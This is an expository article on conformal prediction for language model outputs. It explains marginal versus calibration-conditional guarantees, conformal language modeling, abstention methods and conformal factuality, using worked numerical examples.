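# What conformal guarantees on language model outputs certify

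## How conformal calibration works and what its probability refers to (to 2021)

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that attach an error rate to a predictive model's output without assuming anything about how the model works. The user gathers labelled examples that were not used to train the model, measures how badly the model does on each, and picks a cutoff from those measurements. A theorem then bounds how often a new case will fall on the wrong side of the cutoff. Vladimir Vovk and co-workers introduced the approach in 1999, and its early uses were mostly in classification and regression. Since 2023, researchers have also applied it to large language models, which write text in reply to a prompt. There, an error might be a set of candidate answers with no acceptable answer in it, or a paragraph that still contains a false statement.

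The theorems do not depend on a model's architecture, size or training, so a proof from 2021 still applies to a language model from 2026. When ordinary conformal prediction guarantees that an answer is "correct with probability 90%", it means that if many teams each collected their own calibration examples, set their own cutoffs and answered one question each, 90% of those answers would be correct. Someone running a single system usually wants a different guarantee, that 90% of that system's future answers will be correct. This requires a more cautious cutoff, a larger set of calibration examples, or both.

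### From scores to a threshold

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which goes back to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and co-workers. The user trains the model on one part of the data and uses the other part, the calibration set, only to set the cutoff. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) illustrate the method's four steps with an image classifier that assigns a probability to each class.

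1. Choose a scorer, a function s(x, y) that rates how poorly a candidate answer y fits an input x. Higher means worse. For the classifier, s can be one minus the probability that the model gives to class y.
2. Take n calibration cases with known correct answers, and compute the score of the correct answer in each.
3. Pick a tolerated error rate α and sort the n scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
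4. For a new input, return every candidate answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose n = 25 and α = 0.2. Then (n+1)(1−α) = 26 × 0.8 = 20.8, which rounds up to k = 21. If the 21st smallest score is 0.7, the set for a new image contains every class that the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. That may be one class for a clear photograph and two or three for a blurred one.

The guarantee concerns coverage, the probability that the returned set contains the correct answer. By step 4, the set contains the correct answer exactly when that answer's score is at or below the threshold. Whether it does therefore depends only on where the new score falls among the 25 earlier scores.

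### Why a new case falls under the threshold

The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability. A list of random quantities is exchangeable if it has the same joint distribution in any order. Independent draws from one distribution have this property, and so do draws without replacement from a finite collection, which are not independent (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). In practice, the assumption means that if the new case were shuffled in among the calibration cases, nothing about how the cases arose would distinguish it from them.

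Write S₁, …, Sₙ for the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ for the score of the correct answer in the new case. The user fixed the scorer before looking at any of these cases, so the n+1 scores are exchangeable too. Assume for simplicity that no two of them are equal, and sort all n+1 together. By exchangeability the new score is equally likely to occupy each of the n+1 positions. It lies at or below the kth smallest calibration score exactly when it occupies one of the first k positions, and therefore

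P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ threshold) = k/(n+1) ≥ 1−α.

The inequality holds because k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up. Since rounding up adds less than one, coverage also stays below 1−α + 1/(n+1). With 25 cases and α = 0.2, coverage is 21/26, or about 0.81.

The "+1" matters when calibration cases are few. Without it, a user would take rank ⌈n(1−α)⌉ = 20 and get coverage of 20/26, about 0.77, which is short of the target. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that when n times the target coverage is a whole number, the average coverage of this uncorrected rule falls short of the target by the target divided by n+1. If α is smaller than 1/(n+1), the rank k exceeds n, so no calibration score can serve as the threshold. By convention the threshold is then infinite and the set contains every possible answer. With 25 cases, a user cannot get an informative set for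 any error rate below about 4%.

The proof does not require a good scorer. If the scores were random noise, the guarantee would still hold, and the set would be a random sample of the possible answers, large enough to reach the target coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates conclude that the usefulness of the sets depends almost entirely on the scorer. The proof does require the scorer to stay fixed. In a textbook exercise by Angelopoulos and colleagues, a user calibrates two trained models and keeps whichever had the lower error on the calibration set. The coverage guarantee no longer applies, because the calibration cases, unlike the new case, helped to choose the scorer.

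### One calibration set has one coverage rate

The proof treats the calibration scores and the new score as random, so the figure of 21/26 is an average over possible draws of both the 25 calibration cases and the new case. Such a guarantee is called marginal. A deployment, however, has only one calibration set, so its threshold is fixed and a definite share of future cases will fall under it. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, call this share the calibration-conditional coverage and stress that the usual guarantee controls only its mean.

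For independent draws with continuous scores, this share has an exact distribution that is the same for every model and dataset. Let F(t) be the share of future cases with a score of at most t. The realised coverage is F evaluated at the threshold. Applying F to a continuous random score gives a uniform random number between 0 and 1, so the realised coverage behaves like the kth smallest of n independent uniform numbers. It therefore follows the Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k, a single-humped curve between 0 and 1. The mean of this distribution, k/(n+1), is the marginal guarantee.

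For n = 25 and α = 0.2, true coverage follows a Beta(21, 5) distribution across calibration sets, with a mean of about 0.81 and a standard deviation of about 0.08. About 42% of calibration sets of this size produce a threshold whose true coverage is below the 80% target, and about 9% produce one below 70%. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.01, and coverage typically lies between 0.88 and 0.92. For this reason, Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes.

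| Calibration cases (n) | Tolerated error (α) | Rank (k) | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is more than 5 points below target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 21 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 21% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 28 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 81 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 901 | 0.90 | 0.01 | below 0.01% |

Ramos and colleagues, who give the n = 30 case, add that about 4% of such calibration sets give coverage below 0.80 when the target is 0.90. The spread in coverage shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes roughly four times as many labelled cases, which is a real constraint when an expert has to label each one.

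A marginal guarantee alone would permit much worse coverage on some calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues show this for full conformal prediction, the original variant, in which the scorer itself may depend on all the data. For any distribution with continuous inputs, they construct a scorer that gives zero coverage on close to a fraction α of calibration sets. The marginal guarantee still holds because coverage on the remaining sets is high enough to raise the average to the guaranteed level. The scorer is contrived, and the Beta law excludes this behaviour for split conformal prediction with independent data.

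The Beta law, however, requires more than exchangeability. If n+1 cases make up an entire population and are shuffled, they are exchangeable and the marginal proof holds. But once n of them are known, the last one is determined, so coverage given the calibration set is either 0 or 1. The textbook therefore restricts its positive results on coverage given the calibration set to independent draws from one distribution (i.i.d.). Ramos and colleagues cite a 2025 result that derives the Beta law from exchangeability, but for a slightly different quantity, the long-run share of covered cases in an unlimited stream of test cases that are exchangeable with the calibration cases.

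Researchers commonly split a labelled dataset at random many times, calibrate on one part, measure coverage on the other, and average the results. This average tests the marginal guarantee. For n = 25 it should be near 0.81, even though the coverage of individual thresholds varies widely around that figure. Coverage measured on a single split varies even more, because the test set is finite too. With 25 calibration cases and 100 test cases, the formula that Angelopoulos and Bates give puts the standard deviation of measured coverage at about 0.085, against 0.076 for an infinite test set. A paper that reports only the mean over 100 splits omits the spread across splits, which an operator with one calibration set would most want to see.

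### A guarantee with two layers

Such an operator can ask for a different kind of statement, a calibration-conditional guarantee:

P(error rate on new cases ≤ ε) ≥ 1−δ.

The (ε, δ) guarantee contains two probabilities. The outer one, 1−δ, is taken over random draws of the calibration set. The inner one is the error rate, which is the probability of an error on a new case with the calibration set held fixed. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of the calibration sets that the user might draw give a threshold with a true error rate of at most 20%. Once the set is drawn, its threshold either meets the 20% limit or does not. The 95% is a property of the procedure, so the user cannot tell from it whether that particular threshold meets the limit.

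Statisticians have worked with statements of this form since the 1940s as tolerance regions, such as a region that contains 90% of future points with 99% confidence. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that split conformal prediction also provides such guarantees when run at a somewhat stricter error rate. A simple method is to replace ε with ε − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For 100 cases, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, this gives an error rate of about 0.08. He also gave an exact condition based on the binomial distribution, under which a rate just below 0.15 is enough. Papers often call these PAC guarantees, for "probably approximately correct", and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes calibration-conditional coverage as an increasingly popular line of work.

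In 2021 two papers carried the two-layer form beyond coverage. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, replace the yes-or-no event of a missed answer with a loss, a number that measures how bad one output is. The risk is the average loss over cases. In their example of classifying brain scans, leaving a stroke out of the set of possible diagnoses costs 100, while leaving out "normal" costs 0.1. (Conformal risk control, a later method, bounds the average loss marginally instead.)

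The procedure uses a single parameter λ, with larger values giving larger sets, and requires a monotone loss, here one that never rises as the sets grow. For each λ, the user takes the average loss on the calibration set and adds a safety margin, which gives an upper bound on the true risk that holds with probability 1−δ. The user then picks the smallest λ for which the bound is below the target at that value and at every larger one. Because the loss is monotone, searching over many values of λ does not multiply the chance of error. The chosen λ can be too small only if the bound fails at the one point where the true risk crosses the target, and the chance of that is at most δ.

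### Calibration as hypothesis testing

Some systems have several settings, and their error rate may not consistently rise or fall as the user adjusts them. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) handles these systems by recasting calibration as hypothesis testing. The user lists configurations, each a complete choice of settings, and for each one states the null hypothesis that its true risk exceeds ε. From the calibration cases, the user then computes a p-value, which is the probability, or an upper bound on it, of a result at least this favourable if the hypothesis were true. A small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis, so the user accepts the configuration.

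When every calibration case counts as either a success or a failure, the p-value comes from the binomial distribution. For one configuration with 100 independent cases, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the expected number of failures would be 20 if the true error rate were exactly 20%. The probability of 13 or fewer failures would be 0.047, and the probability of 14 or fewer would be 0.080. Because δ is 0.05, the configuration passes with at most 13 failures. If its true error rate were above 20%, the probability of 13 or fewer failures would be even lower. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) uses the same p-value for language models and relies on this last step in its proof.

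So with 100 cases, certifying at 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at most 20% requires an observed rate of at most 13%. Cruder bounds require a lower observed rate. Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest general-purpose bound, would allow only 7 failures. Bates and colleagues advise always using the exact binomial calculation when the loss is either 0 or 1.

The number 13 also connects this test to the ranks used in split conformal prediction. With n = 100 and α = 0.2, the marginal method sets the threshold at rank 81, which leaves 19 calibration scores above it. About 46% of calibration sets then give a true coverage below 80%. Moving the threshold to rank 87 leaves 13 scores above it and reduces that share to under 5%. Average coverage rises to 87/101, about 86%, so the stronger guarantee typically requires larger prediction sets.

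### Why testing many configurations needs a correction

The calculation above applies to one configuration chosen in advance. Suppose the user tries 20 configurations, each with a true error rate of 20% or slightly above. Each has a nearly 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one passing would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)²⁰, or about 62%, so a user who kept whichever configuration passed would certify an unsafe one more often than not. Tests on a shared calibration set are not independent, so the true probability may be lower, but it is not guaranteed to be at most 5%.

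The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of configurations. It works however the tests depend on one another, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. With 20 configurations, each p-value must be at most 0.0025, and the number of failures allowed in 100 drops from 13 to 9. A system with three settings and ten values for each has 1,000 configurations, which lowers the number allowed to 5. When the list is long, most safe configurations would fail a test this strict.

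Fixed sequence testing is less conservative because it tests each configuration at the full level δ. The user orders the configurations before looking at the calibration data, usually from most to least cautious, then tests them in that order and stops at the first one that fails. The procedure accepts an unsafe configuration only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which has probability at most δ. A badly chosen order doesn't affect the guarantee, but it makes the user stop early, with fewer configurations to choose from.

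With either method, the probability that all accepted configurations meet the risk limit is at least 1−δ. The user may therefore choose freely among them, even using the same calibration data, and can for example take the one with the smallest sets. The user in the textbook exercise lacked this protection when choosing between two models. If no configuration passes, the procedure certifies nothing, and the user has to abstain or accept a looser target. This happens more often than one might expect from the theorem, because some error rates are out of reach for a given model and number of cases. Like the Beta law, the testing argument assumes that the calibration cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the new ones.

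### What can vary once the output is text

Neither the rank argument nor the binomial test requires the output to be a class label. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses the same threshold at rank ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the same proof for written answers, with prompts and reference answers in place of images and classes. However, the number of things that can differ from one case to the next changes to four.

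- The prompt, which comes from some population of questions or tasks.
- The sampled response. A language model usually draws its words at random, so the same prompt can produce different texts on different runs.
- The label, the judgement by a person or a program that a response is right or wrong. Quach and colleagues treat the rule that accepts or rejects a response as random in its own right, because it may rest on a reference answer that another annotator would have written differently.
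- The calibration draw, meaning the particular collection of prompts, responses and labels from which the user sets the threshold.

A marginal guarantee averages over the calibration draw, the new prompt, its response and its label together. A two-layer guarantee has an outer probability over the calibration draw and an inner probability over the other three. The model, its sampling settings and the scorer are fixed in both. Both guarantees average over prompts, and exact coverage for each individual prompt cannot in general be guaranteed without further assumptions.

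## Sampling until the set holds an acceptable answer (2023)

Split conformal prediction ends by returning every candidate answer whose score is at or below the threshold. An image classifier can do this easily because it has a short list of candidates. A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token responses. A threshold would still define a set, but nobody could list or read it. Many differently worded responses may also be acceptable, and changing a single word can make one of them wrong.

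Conformal language modeling, a method from Quach and colleagues, samples responses from the model one at a time and collects them until the set probably holds an acceptable one. The user calibrates the rule for stopping instead of a cutoff on all possible strings, so the strings don't have to be listed.

To see why this can work, suppose each draw is independently acceptable with a known probability p. The chance that k draws all fail is (1−p)ᵏ, so keeping it at or below ε takes k = ⌈ln ε / ln(1−p)⌉ draws. With p = 0.6 and ε = 0.2, two draws are enough. In practice, p varies by prompt and the user doesn't know it, so the method decides when to stop using clues from the responses, such as the probability the model assigned to each one.

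### The sampling loop

The method needs a quality score for single responses, a similarity score for pairs of responses, and a confidence score for the whole set. Each score has its own threshold. For a new prompt, the set starts empty and these steps repeat:

1. Draw a response from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality is below λ₂.
3. Discard it if its similarity to any response already in the set is above λ₁.
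4. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop if confidence in the set is now at least λ₃.

In the experiments, the loop also stops after 20 draws, including discarded ones. It then returns whatever it has collected, which could be an empty set.

Quach and colleagues measured a response's quality by the probability the model gave it, adjusted for length. They measured similarity by ROUGE-L, which is based on word overlap. They compared several confidence scores. First-K counts the responses, Max takes the quality of the best one, and Sum adds up the qualities. Like any scorer, these measures need not be accurate, but the user must settle on them before calibration.

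### Calibrating three thresholds at once

A stricter quality threshold removes bad responses but may also remove the only acceptable one. It can make the loop run longer too, because the set fills more slowly. The error rate therefore need not consistently rise or fall as the user raises a threshold, so the method uses Learn Then Test. The user lists a finite grid of threshold triples and runs the loop with each triple on each calibration prompt. The loss is 1 if the final set holds no acceptable response and 0 otherwise, and the binomial test applies to these losses.

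Quach and colleagues test the triples with fixed sequence testing, using a separate part of the labelled data to set the order. They compare triples on error rate and on an inefficiency score, which combines the size of the set with the share of draws that came after the first acceptable response. On the separate data, they keep only the triples that no other triple beats on both measures, and sort them from most to least likely to meet the target. They then test in that order on the remaining calibration data and choose the passing triple with the lowest inefficiency score.

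If no triple passes, the method abstains on the whole task, so even easy prompts get no set.

Calibration can also require many judgements, because each prompt may have 20 responses to label. *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (2024) introduced a successor, SCOPE-Gen, that generates candidates and then filters them in separate steps. SCOPE-Gen uses ordinary conformal prediction instead of Learn Then Test and needs far fewer acceptability checks.

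### What the guarantee covers

For the chosen triple, Quach and colleagues prove that

P( P(at least one response in the set is acceptable | calibration set) ≥ 1−ε ) ≥ 1−δ.

This is the two-layer form, where an error now means a set with no acceptable response.

The guarantee does not identify which response is acceptable, and the others may all be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, which tolerates an error rate of 70%, the loop generated three reports on a chest X-ray before stopping, and only the third counted as acceptable. If each set of three contains at most one acceptable report, a reader who picks at random will be right at most a third of the time. Picking the response with the highest score may help, but the theorem does not cover that choice, and the paper's news examples include high-scoring summaries that are less acceptable than lower-scoring ones.

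A separate guarantee covers parts of responses, called components, which in the experiments are sentences. The user splits every response in the set into sentences, scores each sentence, and keeps those that score at least γ. Calibration chooses γ so that

P( P(every kept component is correct | calibration set) ≥ 1−α ) ≥ 1−δ.

Keeping any wrong sentence counts as an error, so keeping no sentences counts as a success. To calibrate γ, the user scores the sentences from all 20 draws for each calibration prompt. The final set for a new prompt contains at most 20 draws, so it offers no more chances for a mistake than the full 20 would. The same γ therefore works with any thresholds for the sampling loop.

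The kept sentences may come from several responses, including unacceptable ones, so together they may not form an acceptable response. Both guarantees hold at once with probability at least 1−2δ over calibration sets. The error rates for new prompts can also add up, so with ε = α = 0.2, the guarantees ensure only that at least 60% of prompts get both an acceptable response and an error-free selection of sentences.

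### What the error rate averages over

The binomial test requires independent losses. Quach and colleagues obtain them by treating the prompts as independent draws from one population and sampling fresh responses for each. The steps within one run of the loop depend on each other, since the loop decides after each draw whether to continue, but the losses are still independent because each prompt contributes only one. The error rate is therefore an average over both the prompts and the random responses to them.

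Such an average can hide large differences between prompts. Suppose half of all prompts are easy and yield an acceptable response on 60% of draws, and the other half are hard and yield one on only 5%. The user keeps every response and chooses only the number of draws.

| Draws | Easy prompts that fail | Hard prompts that fail | All prompts that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 95% | 67.5% |
| 5 | 1% | 77% | 39% |
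| 17 | below 0.01% | 42% | 20.9% |
| 18 | below 0.01% | 40% | 19.9% |
| 20 | below 0.01% | 36% | 17.9% |
| 40 | below 0.01% | 13% | 6.4% |

Eighteen draws meet an overall error target of 20%, but the hard prompts fail about 40% of the time and account for nearly all the errors. A user who put the average success rate of 32.5% into the earlier formula would stop after five draws and get an error rate of 39%. A stopping rule based on the responses could draw more often for hard prompts, if the responses to them score lower. But hard prompts need 32 draws each to bring their own error rate down to 20%, more than the cap of 20.

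Suppose the user sends the same prompt again and gets a new set of 18 draws. If the first set held no acceptable response, the prompt is almost certainly hard, so the second set has a 40% chance of failing too. Someone who asks one hard question every day will face that failure rate indefinitely, and the guarantee will still hold.

Repeated prompts also distort calibration. A user might collect 10 sets for each of 10 prompts and treat them as 100 independent cases. For a 20% target and δ = 0.05, a configuration again passes only if at most 13 of the 100 sets fail. Seventeen draws give a true error rate of 20.9%, so this configuration should rarely pass. It would pass about 3% of the time with 100 different prompts, but about 16% of the time with 10 prompts repeated 10 times.

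The guarantee also applies only to the model and sampling settings used in calibration. Temperature, the setting that controls how random the draws are, affects how often each prompt yields an acceptable response. It also changes the probabilities behind the quality scores, so an old threshold may no longer have the same effect. A new model version can change both the success rates and the scores, and the guarantee can break even if single responses become more accurate on average. Suppose an update raises the success rate per draw from 60% to 90% on easy prompts but lowers it from 5% to 3% on hard ones. The accuracy of a single response rises from 32.5% to 46.5%, yet 18 draws now fail on 29% of prompts instead of 20%. After a change to the model or sampling settings, the user has to calibrate again with new responses.

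### The experiments of 2023

Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, using models that are small by present standards. They trained a model combining an image encoder with GPT-2 small to write radiology reports from chest X-rays. They fine-tuned T5-XL, which has about 3 billion parameters, to summarise news articles. They used LLaMA-13B to answer trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, with 32 worked examples in the prompt and no further training. They used programs to check whether responses were acceptable by comparing them with reference answers.

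The team ran 100 trials with δ = 0.05. In each trial they used 10% of the evaluation data to order the threshold triples, 20% to test them, and 70% to measure the error rate. Testing the triples therefore used about 1,500 news articles, and about 3,000 cases for each of the other tasks. The average error rate was often close to the target and never exceeded it. The average does not test the outer layer of the guarantee, which would require counting the trials whose error rate exceeded the target.

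On the trivia questions, Max and Sum produced sets less than half the size of those from First-K, averaged over the attainable targets that a single draw would not meet. On the two tasks with longer responses, First-K's sets were competitive in size, but Max made far fewer unnecessary draws. Scoring components with a separate classifier recovered more of the reference text than scoring them with the model's own probabilities.

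### Abstaining on some prompts instead of all

With a cap of 20 draws, no thresholds can bring the error rate in the easy-and-hard example below 17.9%, the rate when the user keeps every response. Useful targets therefore lie between 17.9% and 67.5%, the error rate of a single draw. The safety margin in the binomial test narrows this range further. With 100 calibration prompts, the 20-draw configuration would pass the test for a 20% target only about 12% of the time. An even chance of passing would require about 1,000 prompts.

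*Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave a correct answer within 25 draws on about 85% of the problems, so the lowest possible error rate was about 15%. Conformal language modeling returned no configuration for target error rates below 20%, and it succeeded in every trial only for targets of 25% or higher. Shahrokhi and colleagues attribute the gap to the method's filters, which sometimes discard correct answers.

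Their own method, generative prediction sets, fixes the number of responses to draw for each prompt before drawing any, which reduces the problem to ordinary conformal prediction of a number.

1. For each calibration prompt, record how many draws it took to get an acceptable response. If none of 25 draws succeeded, record 26.
2. Train a predictor on separate data to estimate a prompt's success rate per draw, for example from a model's internal activations. The formula ⌈ln α / ln(1−p)⌉ then turns the estimate into a first guess at the number of draws.
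3. Compute how far the recorded number exceeds the guess for each calibration prompt, counting zero if it does not. Take the conformal threshold of these excesses and add it to the guess for each new prompt.
4. If the total is above 25, abstain on that prompt. Otherwise draw that many responses and return them all.

The resulting guarantee is marginal. To compare fairly with conformal language modeling, Shahrokhi and colleagues used the Beta law to find the stricter marginal level that also gives a two-layer guarantee. With a 10% target and 1,250 calibration problems from MATH, this level was about 8.1%.

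Abstention counts as coverage because, formally, the method then returns the set of all possible responses, which is sure to contain an acceptable one. In the easy-and-hard example with α = 0.2, a perfect predictor would assign 2 draws to easy prompts and 32 to hard ones. The method would answer the easy prompts with 84% success and abstain on all the hard ones. Its coverage would be 92% with abstentions counted, but only 42% of prompts would get a sampled set with an acceptable response, compared with 80% if every prompt got 18 draws. But the method would need far fewer draws and would flag the prompts that are likely to fail.

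Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues make this kind of abstention explicit in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025). They let a set include a label called "everything else", which stands for all the responses the model has not produced. Any target is then attainable, and the aim is to use the label as rarely as possible. They also added the label to the two older methods to see how often each would need it.

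| Method | Task and model | Target coverage | Measured coverage, with abstention counted | Prompts with abstention or "everything else" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal language modeling | DS-1000 (data-science code), GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Generative prediction sets | DS-1000, GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 96% | 84% |
| Conformal language modeling | GSM8K (school mathematics), Mixtral-8x7B | 95% | 93% | 70% |
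| SCOPE-Gen | GSM8K, Mixtral-8x7B | 95% | 93% | 61% |
| Method of Noorani and colleagues | GSM8K, Mixtral-8x7B | 95% | 95% | 16% |

On GSM8K the methods have nearly equal coverage but differ greatly in usefulness. Subtracting the last column from measured coverage shows that sets held the correct answer without the extra label 79% of the time for the method of Noorani and colleagues and 23% of the time for conformal language modeling, with the same average number of draws. *Conf-Gen* (2026), a general framework for generative models, includes a similar "Abstain" element and acknowledges that the guarantee is vacuous whenever a set contains it.

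### A floor under the error rate

Another way to handle unattainable targets is to estimate the lowest attainable error rate and guarantee nothing below it. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, call this rate the minimum risk level. It is the probability that none of a fixed number of draws is acceptable, which no rule for selecting among the draws can reduce. They estimate it by dividing the number of calibration prompts without an acceptable draw by n+1. They then calibrate a single threshold on a confidence score, with a marginal guarantee for target error rates at or above the minimum risk level.

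The tests covered six datasets and five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with 20 draws per prompt. Averaged over 100 random splits, coverage typically fell short for targets below the floor and was close to or above the target otherwise. More draws lowered the floor, with diminishing returns.

The stated floor is slightly too low for their threshold rule, which adds one failure to the count to allow for the new case. If 15 of 100 calibration prompts have no acceptable draw, the stated floor is 15/101, or 14.9%, but no threshold satisfies the rule for any target below 16/101, or 15.8%. Random error in the estimate is a bigger problem with small calibration sets. If the true floor is 21%, about 36% of calibration sets with 100 prompts would make a 20% target look attainable. Li and colleagues calibrated on about 2,000 prompts in their default setting, where both effects are small.

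Other methods set separate limits for failing to draw an acceptable response and for filtering it out afterwards. *SAFER* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2025) chooses the smallest number of draws for which an exact binomial bound on the sampling failure rate is at most α, and abstains on the whole task if the cap on draws is too low to achieve this. Otherwise, it calibrates a filter so that the probability of removing every acceptable response is at most β. The combined limit on the probability of ending with no acceptable response is α + β − αβ, or 9.75% when both are 5%.

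Wang and colleagues state this limit with confidence 1−δ over calibration sets, but conformal risk control, which they use for the filter, bounds only an average over those sets. In their experiments on TriviaQA with LLaMA-3.1-8B, the error rate averaged 8.4% with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points across runs. The limit is less than one standard deviation above that average, so probably more than 5% of runs exceeded it, although some of the spread comes from the finite test sets.

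*MiRD* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also separates the two kinds of error and shows how much the floor depends on the definition of an acceptable answer. It used the same model and dataset and accepted a response if its similarity to the reference answer reached a cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the share of questions with no acceptable response in 20 draws from 0.4% to 7.6%.

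At the stricter cutoff, the failure rate was 13.5% after 5 draws and 7.6% after 20. If all questions were equally hard and the draws independent, it would have fallen to about 0.03% after 20. The smaller drop suggests that real questions vary in difficulty much as in the easy-and-hard example, with a group on which the model almost never succeeds.

For some questions, neither more draws nor a somewhat larger model helps much. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) drew 50 responses to each question in SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. With Qwen3-8B and a coverage target of 90%, actual coverage was 36.7%, equal to the share of test questions whose correct answer appeared among the draws. With Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, that share was 36.6%. Azizi recommends reporting ordinary coverage, coverage with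 abstention counted, and the abstention rate together.

Useful abstention also requires a way to tell when the correct answer is missing. Noorani and colleagues estimate the probability of unseen answers from the share of draws whose answer appeared only once. In Azizi's tests across 29 combinations of model and dataset, this estimate was barely better than chance at detecting missing answers, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A trained detector scored 0.78. The estimate measures variety instead of correctness, so if a model gives the same wrong answer 50 times, the estimated probability of an unseen answer is zero.

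## Deleting claims until the remaining ones are correct (2024)

A reader given a set of 20 responses has to work out which one is acceptable. Mohri and Hashimoto's method, conformal factuality, instead returns a single response after deleting the claims in it that are most likely to be wrong. A claim is a single checkable statement, such as "she was born in 1848". Calibration determines how confident the system must be in a claim to keep it. Conformal language modeling already offered a guarantee of this kind for sentences collected from several responses, but only as an addition to the set, whereas conformal factuality outputs only the shortened response.

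### From a set of answers to one shortened answer

Conformal prediction produces sets, so Mohri and Hashimoto treated a response as the set of statements that entail it. A statement entails a response if the response must be true whenever the statement is. In their example, the question is where Abraham Lincoln was born, and the reference answer is Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. That answer entails "Lincoln was born in Kentucky", so a model that gives this response is correct.

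Now collect every statement that entails a response y, and call the collection E(y). For "Lincoln was born in Kentucky", it includes "Lincoln was born in Hodgenville, Kentucky" and "Lincoln was born in Louisville, Kentucky". The response is correct exactly when the reference y* belongs to this collection:

y* entails y if and only if y* ∈ E(y).

A response is therefore correct when its set contains the reference, which is the coverage event of ordinary conformal prediction. An image classifier raises its coverage by adding classes to the set. A language model can do the same by being less specific, because more statements entail a vague response than a precise one. Every statement entails a response that makes no claim, so that response's set contains every statement. Nobody has to write these sets down, because the user sees only the response.

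### Splitting, scoring, deleting and merging

Deleting claims is a simple way to make a response less specific. Mohri and Hashimoto do this in four steps, and in their experiment they used GPT-4 for all the language work.

1. Split the response into small claims that can stand alone.
2. Score each claim. A high score here means high confidence, the reverse of the convention for image classes. For their best scorer, GPT-4 wrote five more responses to the same prompt, and a claim scored higher the more of them supported it.
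3. Delete every claim that scores below the threshold.
4. Merge the remaining claims into readable text.

To set the threshold, the user labels every claim in the calibration responses as true or false. Each response then contributes one number, which *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) explains is the highest score among the claims that the reference does not entail. A threshold above that number removes every false claim from the response, and a threshold below it leaves at least one. A response without false claims contributes the lowest possible value.

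Suppose there are nine calibration responses, and their highest-scoring false claims have scores of 0.12, 0.25, 0.31, 0.40, 0.48, 0.55, 0.63, 0.70 and 0.90. With α = 0.2, the usual rank is (9+1) × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.70. If a new response has five claims with scores of 0.95, 0.82, 0.74, 0.66 and 0.30, the method keeps the first three.

The proof is the rank argument from split conformal prediction, applied to the highest-scoring false claim in the new response. With probability 8/10, that claim scores no higher than the threshold, and the filter removes it along with every other false claim. (An exact tie would let it through, so Mohri and Hashimoto add a little random noise to the scores.) For α of at least 1/(n+1), their theorem states that

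1−α ≤ P(the reference entails the shortened response) ≤ 1−α + 1/(n+1).

This guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over random draws of the calibration set and the test response. With only nine calibration responses, the true rate for a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points.

The upper bound means the filter is not much stricter than necessary. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) points out that this bound assumes every response contains a false claim, but that it still holds approximately if the share of such responses is above α. If a model already gets 95% of its responses entirely right, deleting claims cannot bring that figure down to 80%.

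### One false claim spoils the whole response

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, write the same guarantee in terms of claims:

P(at least one kept claim is false) ≤ α.

Requiring every claim to be correct is a demanding standard for long responses. If a biography makes 12 claims and each has an independent 90% chance of being true, the biography has only a 28% chance of containing no errors.

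The guarantee does not limit the share of false claims. With α = 0.2, suppose 80 of 100 shortened responses keep two true claims each, while the other 20 keep ten false claims each. The guarantee holds, yet 200 of the 360 claims readers see are false. This case is extreme, but a user who wants to know how often a single claim is wrong needs a different guarantee.

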